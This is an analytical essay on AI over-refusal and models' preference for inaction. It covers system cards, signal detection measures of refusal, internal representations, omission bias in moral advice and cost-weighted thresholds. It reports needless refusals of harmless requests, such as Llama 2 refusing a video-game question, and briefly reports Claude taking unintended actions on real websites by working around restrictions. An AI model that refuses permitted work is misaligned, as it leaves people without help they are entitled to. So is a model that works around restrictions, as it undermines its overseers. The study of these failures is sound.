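OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test using legitimate requests, especially on sensitive or easily misinterpreted topics. OpenAI plots helpfulness on these requests against safe handling of harmful ones, and reports that Astra improved on both compared with GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5. It also reports that Astra adds fewer excessive or judgmental caveats, which a count of refusals would miss. The card gives no over-refusal percentages, so readers can't compare the result with a public benchmark or with Anthropic's findings.

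OpenAI built its main set of harmful requests around difficult conversations that its existing models had not yet handled ideally, and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. Selecting cases this way tends to exaggerate a new model's improvement, because the older models are tested on their own known mistakes. If OpenAI chose the legitimate requests in the same way, part of Astra's advantage on over-refusal could come from that selection.

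OpenAI's safety benchmarks test Astra without the additional safeguards used in deployment. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users whom its systems flag as potentially high-risk. A security researcher flagged by mistake may therefore receive more refusals than a test of the ordinary settings would predict.

Developers can also change a model's refusal boundary between releases. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it adjusted both GPT-6.2 models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after the models had become easier to manipulate into giving harmful answers. If the adjustment made the models refuse more, they probably also refused some people with legitimate reasons to ask. The over-refusal results for GPT-6 Astra can't show how often this happened.

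### What developers say about caution

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published principles that discourage needless refusal. Anthropic's constitution says that an unhelpful answer is not automatically safe, and it counts unnecessary caveats and unrequested moralising as faults. OpenAI's Model Spec, its rules for how models should behave, tells models to assume by default that users mean well.

The Model Spec also sets out principles for how models should treat teenagers, and OpenAI's safety policies set stricter limits for users under 18 on subjects such as eating disorders and age-restricted goods. A refusal that would be an error for an adult can therefore be the intended reply to a teenager. The model applies these limits when OpenAI's systems predict that a user is under 18, so it may wrongly refuse an adult whose age they misjudge.

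Principles for a model also have limited influence over safeguards outside it. Fable might follow the constitution and judge a biology question harmless, but a separate classifier could still block it. Anthropic and Waymo both cited "an abundance of caution", Anthropic for the wide margin on Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers and Waymo for its confirmation checks. In both cases, engineers chose to accept some needless stops, so a better-trained model or driving system would not by itself have removed them.

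As a way around the safeguards, organisations with legitimate work in biomedical research or cybersecurity can apply for access to Mythos through Anthropic's verification programmes, which Anthropic had recently expanded when it released version 5.2 in November 2026. Verification provides information about the user that the text of a question can't, much as news of a regional outage provides a car with the reason a traffic light is dark. It is less likely to help a student or hobbyist who has no organisation to apply through.

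A model can also make the opposite error and act when it should stop. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, in most cases by working around a restriction.

Company reports like these are valuable because outsiders seldom see the underlying records. Anthropic has published unflattering results, including higher over-refusal in Sonnet 5. But the companies decide which requests to test, which older models to compare and whether to report a rate or only describe the result. They also often change the model, its instructions and its safeguards at the same time, so a fall in refusals from one system card to the next does not necessarily mean that the training penalty was smaller.

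## Telling justified caution from passivity

A car that stops at a dark junction looks the same whether stopping was wise or needless. To judge the stop, we have to compare it with what crossing would have achieved and risked. Crossing is justified when

b + s > p · h,

where b is the expected benefit of acting, s the harm avoided by not standing idle, p the probability that acting causes harm and h the size of that harm.

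Suppose crossing saves the passengers time worth 2 points and spares the traffic behind them a delay worth 3, while a collision would do 1,000 points of harm. The car should cross if the expected harm is below 5 points, which means a collision risk below 0.5%. Only that risk varies between the rows of the table. The last column shows what the car would do if its designer had left out the delay to the traffic behind it.

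| Risk of collision | Expected harm | Best choice | Choice if delays to others don't count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 1 | Cross | Cross |
| 0.3% | 3 | Cross | Wait |
| 1% | 10 | Wait | Wait |

At 1%, waiting is justified even if the junction turns out to be empty, because the car had to decide on the information it had. At 0.3%, waiting is a mistake caused by leaving out s. A penalised score has much the same form as this rule, with the penalty weight λ in place of h, but it usually leaves out s too.

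The rule compares acting with doing nothing, but a third option is sometimes better than both. Suppose the car can creep across at walking pace, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.2% and the passengers' benefit to 1.5 points. Creeping is then worth 1.5 + 3 − 2 = 2.5 points, compared with 0 for waiting and −5 for crossing at normal speed, so waiting is no longer justified.

For a chat model, p is the probability that an answer leads to harm that wouldn't have happened otherwise. It depends on who tends to send such a request and how easily they could find the answer elsewhere, and neither can be determined from the text of the request. This makes a single refusal hard to judge, so researchers mostly look for patterns across many requests.

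### Sensitivity and threshold

A model that refuses many harmless requests may be bad at recognising which requests are harmful, or it may recognise them well but refuse on slight evidence of harm. Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, separates these two explanations. It assumes that every request carries some amount of evidence of harm and that the model refuses when this evidence exceeds a threshold.

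Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, apply the theory to refusals with two standard formulas:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ · [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The hit rate is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and the false-alarm rate is the over-refusal rate. The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(10%) is −1.28. The *sensitivity* d′ measures how well refusals separate harmful from harmless requests, and is zero for a model that refuses both at the same rate. The *threshold* c is lower for models that refuse more readily.

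Here are two invented models, tested on 300 harmful and 100 harmless requests.

| | Discerning model | Passive model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful requests refused | 270 (90%) | 216 (72%) |
| Harmless requests refused | 10 (10%) | 64 (64%) |
| All requests refused | 280 (70%) | 280 (70%) |
| Sensitivity d′ | 2.56 | 0.22 |
| Threshold c | 0 | −0.47 |

Both models have the same total refusal rate. Raising the passive model's threshold to 0 wouldn't help much, because it would refuse 54% of harmful requests and 46% of harmless ones. If the discerning model became overcautious, with its sensitivity unchanged but its threshold at −0.8, it would refuse 98% of harmful requests and 32% of harmless ones, and raising its threshold would be a sensible fix.

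GPT-3.5 Turbo's OR-Bench scores are a real example. As its refusals of harmless prompts fell over three releases, its threshold rose from −0.90 to 0.42 by these formulas, while its sensitivity hardly changed, from 1.43 to 1.45. The later release refused less but was no better at telling the two kinds of prompt apart. GPT-4 Turbo, which refused as few harmless prompts as that release, had a sensitivity of 2.95. (These values apply only to OR-Bench's hard and harmful sets.)

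Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 models eight kinds of system prompt, including some that stressed answering directly and others that stressed refusing unsafe requests. Sensitivity varied widely between models, from 0.98 to 4.08, but depended little on the prompt. It averaged 2.46 under prompts that stressed answering and 2.25 under prompts that stressed evidence. The prompt affected the threshold more consistently. All 13 models refused more readily when the prompt stressed refusing, with an average threshold of 0.30, compared with 0.55 when it stressed answering. More explicit instructions also lowered the threshold without reliably improving sensitivity. An operator who writes a stricter system prompt can therefore expect more refusals, both justified and unjustified.

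The absolute values are less reliable. Gupta and Tanwisuth count a clarifying question or a safe alternative as a non-refusal, so a model that responds to a harmful request with safe help scores as if it had missed the danger. Their automatic judge agreed with a human rater on only 72 of 105 replies, and most disagreements involved safe help. They also tested the three frontier models on at most 30 requests each, so the gap between GPT-6 Astra's 3.14 and Claude Opus 5.5's 2.88 is little evidence of a real difference.

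### Five tests

Sensitivity and threshold describe how a system errs, but researchers have to run experiments to find out whether inaction was the best policy under the penalty, a learning trap, or a result of overestimated risk.

| Test | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compare with a do-nothing baseline | A system that scores below the baseline isn't following the best policy | A system can beat the baseline and still do almost no useful work |
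| Change the real risk | Whether inaction follows the danger or persists without it | The system may not detect the change, or may react to unfamiliar surroundings |
| Relax the penalty or limit slightly | How much useful work the last bit of strictness prevents | Return can jump even though inaction had been the best policy |
| Start training from a competent policy | Whether useful work survives the full penalty | Training can destroy a useful policy that was still the best one |
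| Look for a safer useful option | A single example can prove that inaction wasn't the best policy | A failed search proves little, and the option may need skills the system lacks |

Relaxing the penalty can make justified caution look like passivity. The warehouse robot's threshold for standing still was 60, and at λ = 61 standing still was correct because careful driving scores −0.1, even though lowering λ to 59 raises the return from 0 to 6. A better check is to train under the relaxed penalty and score the resulting policy under the original one. If it still beats inaction, inaction wasn't the best policy.

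With a cost limit, researchers can also check that each extra unit of permitted cost brings no more return than the one before. The Push robots that Spoor and colleagues trained with the plain update fail this check, because running the looser policy in only some episodes would have outperformed the stricter one.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, show how to vary the real risk while keeping the required knowledge the same. They asked 44 open models whether it was wise to use a given tool in a given situation. For example, a humidifier helps in a very dry room but does harm in a dangerously humid one. A fixed rule scores each action from −3 to +3 by how much closer it brings the room to normal.

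The models' answers followed the direction of the effect but not its size. No model approved actions reliably more often at +3 than at +1, although the rule for justified action depends on the size of the benefit. The typical model approved only about half of the helpful actions. With reasoning switched off, the researchers could measure the threshold well for 21 models, and 18 of those were too reluctant to act.

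Some of that reluctance came from how the questions were worded. Dong and colleagues also asked reversed questions, such as "Is using the tool a mistake?", where "no" means that the model should act. In 4 of the 16 models they tested this way, most of the apparent caution was a preference for the word "no". The other 12 were still reluctant after the researchers adjusted for this preference.

Dong and colleagues then made four models readier to act and tested them on other benchmarks. They measured balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to cases where a model should act and cases where it shouldn't. It rose by up to six points where a model had been too reluctant to act, but mostly fell or barely changed where a model had already been too ready.

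For chat models, researchers can vary the risk in steps. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) uses 300 basic requests on ten topics, such as fraud and privacy, graded into five levels of harm. A model that refuses more often as the level rises is responding to the danger, while one that refuses nearly as often at the lowest level as at the highest is reacting to the topic.

### What models register internally

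Measurements inside a model give direct evidence about how it judges danger, and so about whether it overestimates risk. A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one internally as a long list of numbers. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the numbers for the last token of the user's request with those for the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting markers that close the user's turn.

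The researchers compared the models' internal representations of requests they had handled wrongly with those of requests they had handled correctly. At the end of the request, harmless requests that a model refused were closer to the harmless ones it answered. At the end of the prompt, they were closer to the harmful ones it refused. The models seem to have recognized these requests as harmless and refused them anyway. Harmful requests that the models answered showed the opposite pattern.

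The researchers acknowledge that the model's internal numbers at the end of the prompt might still represent harmfulness, and that the model might have misjudged the request by then. To test this, they asked models directly whether a request could cause harm. Shifting the internal numbers towards the pattern typical of harmful requests changed the answer for a harmless request from "No" to "Certainly". Shifting them towards the pattern typical of refusals generally left the answer at "No", although the same shift made models refuse ordinary harmless requests.

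Zhao and colleagues measured a similarity of only about 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal patterns in Llama 2, where 1 means the same direction. *HARC* (2026) reports the separation between harmfulness and refusal in five model families.

Some over-refusal therefore looks more like a habit than a misjudgement of risk. *Refuse without Refusal* supports this, attributing needless refusals partly to the stock apologies in safety training data rather than to the explanations that accompany them.

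Zhao and colleagues' measurements cover Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, which are all small or old by current standards. A request that lies closer to the harmless group may still be some distance from it, and its position may partly reflect its wording. The measurements also can't show why a model learned to refuse. A model might refuse a request it represents as harmless because refusing earned the highest reward, or because refusing was an easy habit that training never replaced.

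A model's own statements are weaker evidence. Lee (2025), in *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models*, recorded an 86-turn conversation in which a model assessed other companies but repeatedly said it was unable to assess its own provider. Lee calls this "learned incapacity" but makes no claim about its cause, which a single conversation couldn't establish.

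### A preference for inaction in moral dilemmas

Chat models also favour inaction when they give moral advice. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave 22 dilemmas to four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to expose unethical practices at work, and nine set self-interest against the common good. In the moral dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more often than the people did.

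People have this tendency too, and psychologists call it *omission bias*. Yeung combined 21 samples in *Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality* and found a large average effect of 0.80 standard deviations.

Moral dilemmas can exaggerate a bias toward inaction. *Consequences, norms, and inaction* (Baron and Goodwin, 2020) describes standard dilemmas in which following a moral rule means doing nothing, so a strict rule-follower appears to prefer inaction. This overlap doesn't seem to explain the models' answers. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that they preferred inaction whether or not acting would break a rule.

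404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* compares how people and models answered questions such as one about a job that the person hates but that helps many people. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether it meant acting or changing nothing. The models also chose it about half the time when it meant acting, but 99.25% of the time when it meant changing nothing.

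A second experiment, with 474 people, replicated the omission bias and found that most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. A third, with 491 people, found both biases again in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit. There, the gap between "yes" and "no" was 4.6 percentage points for people and 9.8 to 33.7 for the models.

To find the source of the biases, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version fine-tuned as a chatbot showed both biases strongly. The original model, which had only learned to predict text, did not, and neither did Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. The biases therefore probably come from something in the chatbot training, not from fine-tuning in general. This is good evidence for one model family, but chatbot training combines imitation, human preferences and safety data, so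 the comparison can't show that a penalty for harm caused the biases.

In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) criticise the small number of dilemmas in earlier work and build a set of 218, each in two versions. In one example, a friend could kill a badly injured deer to end its suffering. One version asks whether to have the friend do it. In the other, the friend is about to do it, and the question is whether to stop them. Answering "no" to both means preferring inaction regardless of what happens to the deer. The table shows how often models did this.

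| Model family | Smaller model | Larger model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 55.0% | 29.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 49.1% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3.5 | 27.4% | 16.5% |

Larger models were less biased in all three families. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate of this bias among the eight models tested, at 6.3%, but it recommended action in both versions 22.7% of the time, so it was mostly biased in the opposite direction.

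These rates overstate the bias on moral questions in general. The researchers kept only dilemmas on which simulated philosophers of different schools disagreed. The average rate on those was 30%, compared with about 17% on dilemmas drawn at random from the full pool. Inaction also always corresponds to "no" in this design, so a model biased toward the word "no" gets the same score as one biased toward inaction. Separating the two would require reversed questions like those of Dong and colleagues.

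### A kitchen robot and a refused question

Ni and colleagues' kitchen robots picked up an object and then quit. Comparing them with a motionless robot would have been misleading, because they still collected the bonus for picking up the object. Starting from a competent policy was a much more informative test. Robots that had already learned the task kept doing it under the same penalty, so quitting was probably a learning trap.

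Whether carrying the object was also justified depends on what the robot might knock over. The robots that had learned the task first delivered the object in 80.1% of episodes, including 33.6% in which they also moved something else. If a delivery is worth 1 and each of those disturbances does harm h, carrying beats quitting when 33.6h is less than 80.1, or h is below about 2.4. (This assumes that quitting disturbs nothing and ignores disturbances in failed episodes.) Moving a chair by accident surely does less harm than that. In a room full of glassware, quitting could be the right choice, even though the robot quit because it had failed to learn the task.

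A complete test would vary the real risk. If the robots also quit in a kitchen with nothing to knock over, their inaction does not depend on danger.

Llama 2 refused to explain how to kill an opponent in Call of Duty. An answer had practically no chance of causing harm, so even a small benefit to the player would have justified it. A safe and useful answer was also possible, since GPT-4 refused none of the 25 XSTest prompts of this type. Llama 2 refused 96% of them, so its refusal rate for dangerous versions could have been at most 4 percentage points higher. For this type of prompt, its refusals therefore depended very little on the risk.

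Llama 2 refused far fewer safe prompts without Meta's system prompt, and Gupta and Tanwisuth's results suggest that removing it mostly raised the model's threshold for refusing. Confirming this would require comparing refusal rates on unsafe prompts with and without the system prompt. Outsiders can't continue the safety training from a more helpful model because they don't have Meta's data and reward.

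The refusal was clearly needless, and habit explains it better than overestimated risk does. Llama 2's reply explicitly mentioned video games, and Zhao and colleagues found that models including Llama 2 internally represented refused harmless requests similarly to other harmless ones. This evidence doesn't show whether refusing had earned the highest reward in training or was a learning trap.

### Weighing rare harm against many small losses

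Even perfect tests leave open how much a harm should count. Gupta and Tanwisuth suggest designing system prompts so that the threshold suits the relative costs of harmful compliance and needless refusal. In signal detection theory, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is

c = (1/d′) · ln(n · k),

where n is the number of harmless requests for each harmful one, and k is the cost of a needless refusal divided by the cost of a harmful answer.

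Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and consider the discerning model with a sensitivity of 2.56.

| A harmful answer is as bad as | Best threshold | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 needless refusals | 0.27 | 84% | 6% |
| 5,000 needless refusals | −0.63 | 97% | 26% |

Two developers could agree on every fact about this model and still defend over-refusal rates of 6% and 26%. For the passive model, which has a sensitivity of 0.22, the first developer's best threshold would answer almost every request, while the second's would refuse almost every request. Blanket refusal can therefore be justified for a model that can barely tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The developers' disagreement matters less when the model is better at telling them apart. With a sensitivity of 4, even the more cautious developer would refuse only 5.5%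 of harmless requests while catching 99% of harmful ones.

The formula also assumes that small losses add up. If a million people each lose five minutes to a needless refusal, they lose nine and a half years in total, which some people would weigh against a death. Others hold that no number of minor inconveniences can outweigh a death, but applying this consistently would mean banning most driving, since every trip carries a tiny risk of killing someone. Some needless refusals are also more than minor inconveniences, as the example of the parent asking about fever medicine shows.

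Rarer harms take more trials to measure. If 3,000 trials pass without harm, we can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000. A few thousand trials cannot establish a rate of one in a million, so estimating the probability of catastrophic misuse is partly a matter of judgement.

People also disagree about whether causing harm is worse than allowing it. The rule for justified action treats the two alike. Someone who thinks causing harm is worse could consistently answer "no" to both versions of the deer dilemma, so a preference for inaction isn't always an error. But that view can't justify advice that changes when the question is reworded only to swap the meanings of "yes" and "no".
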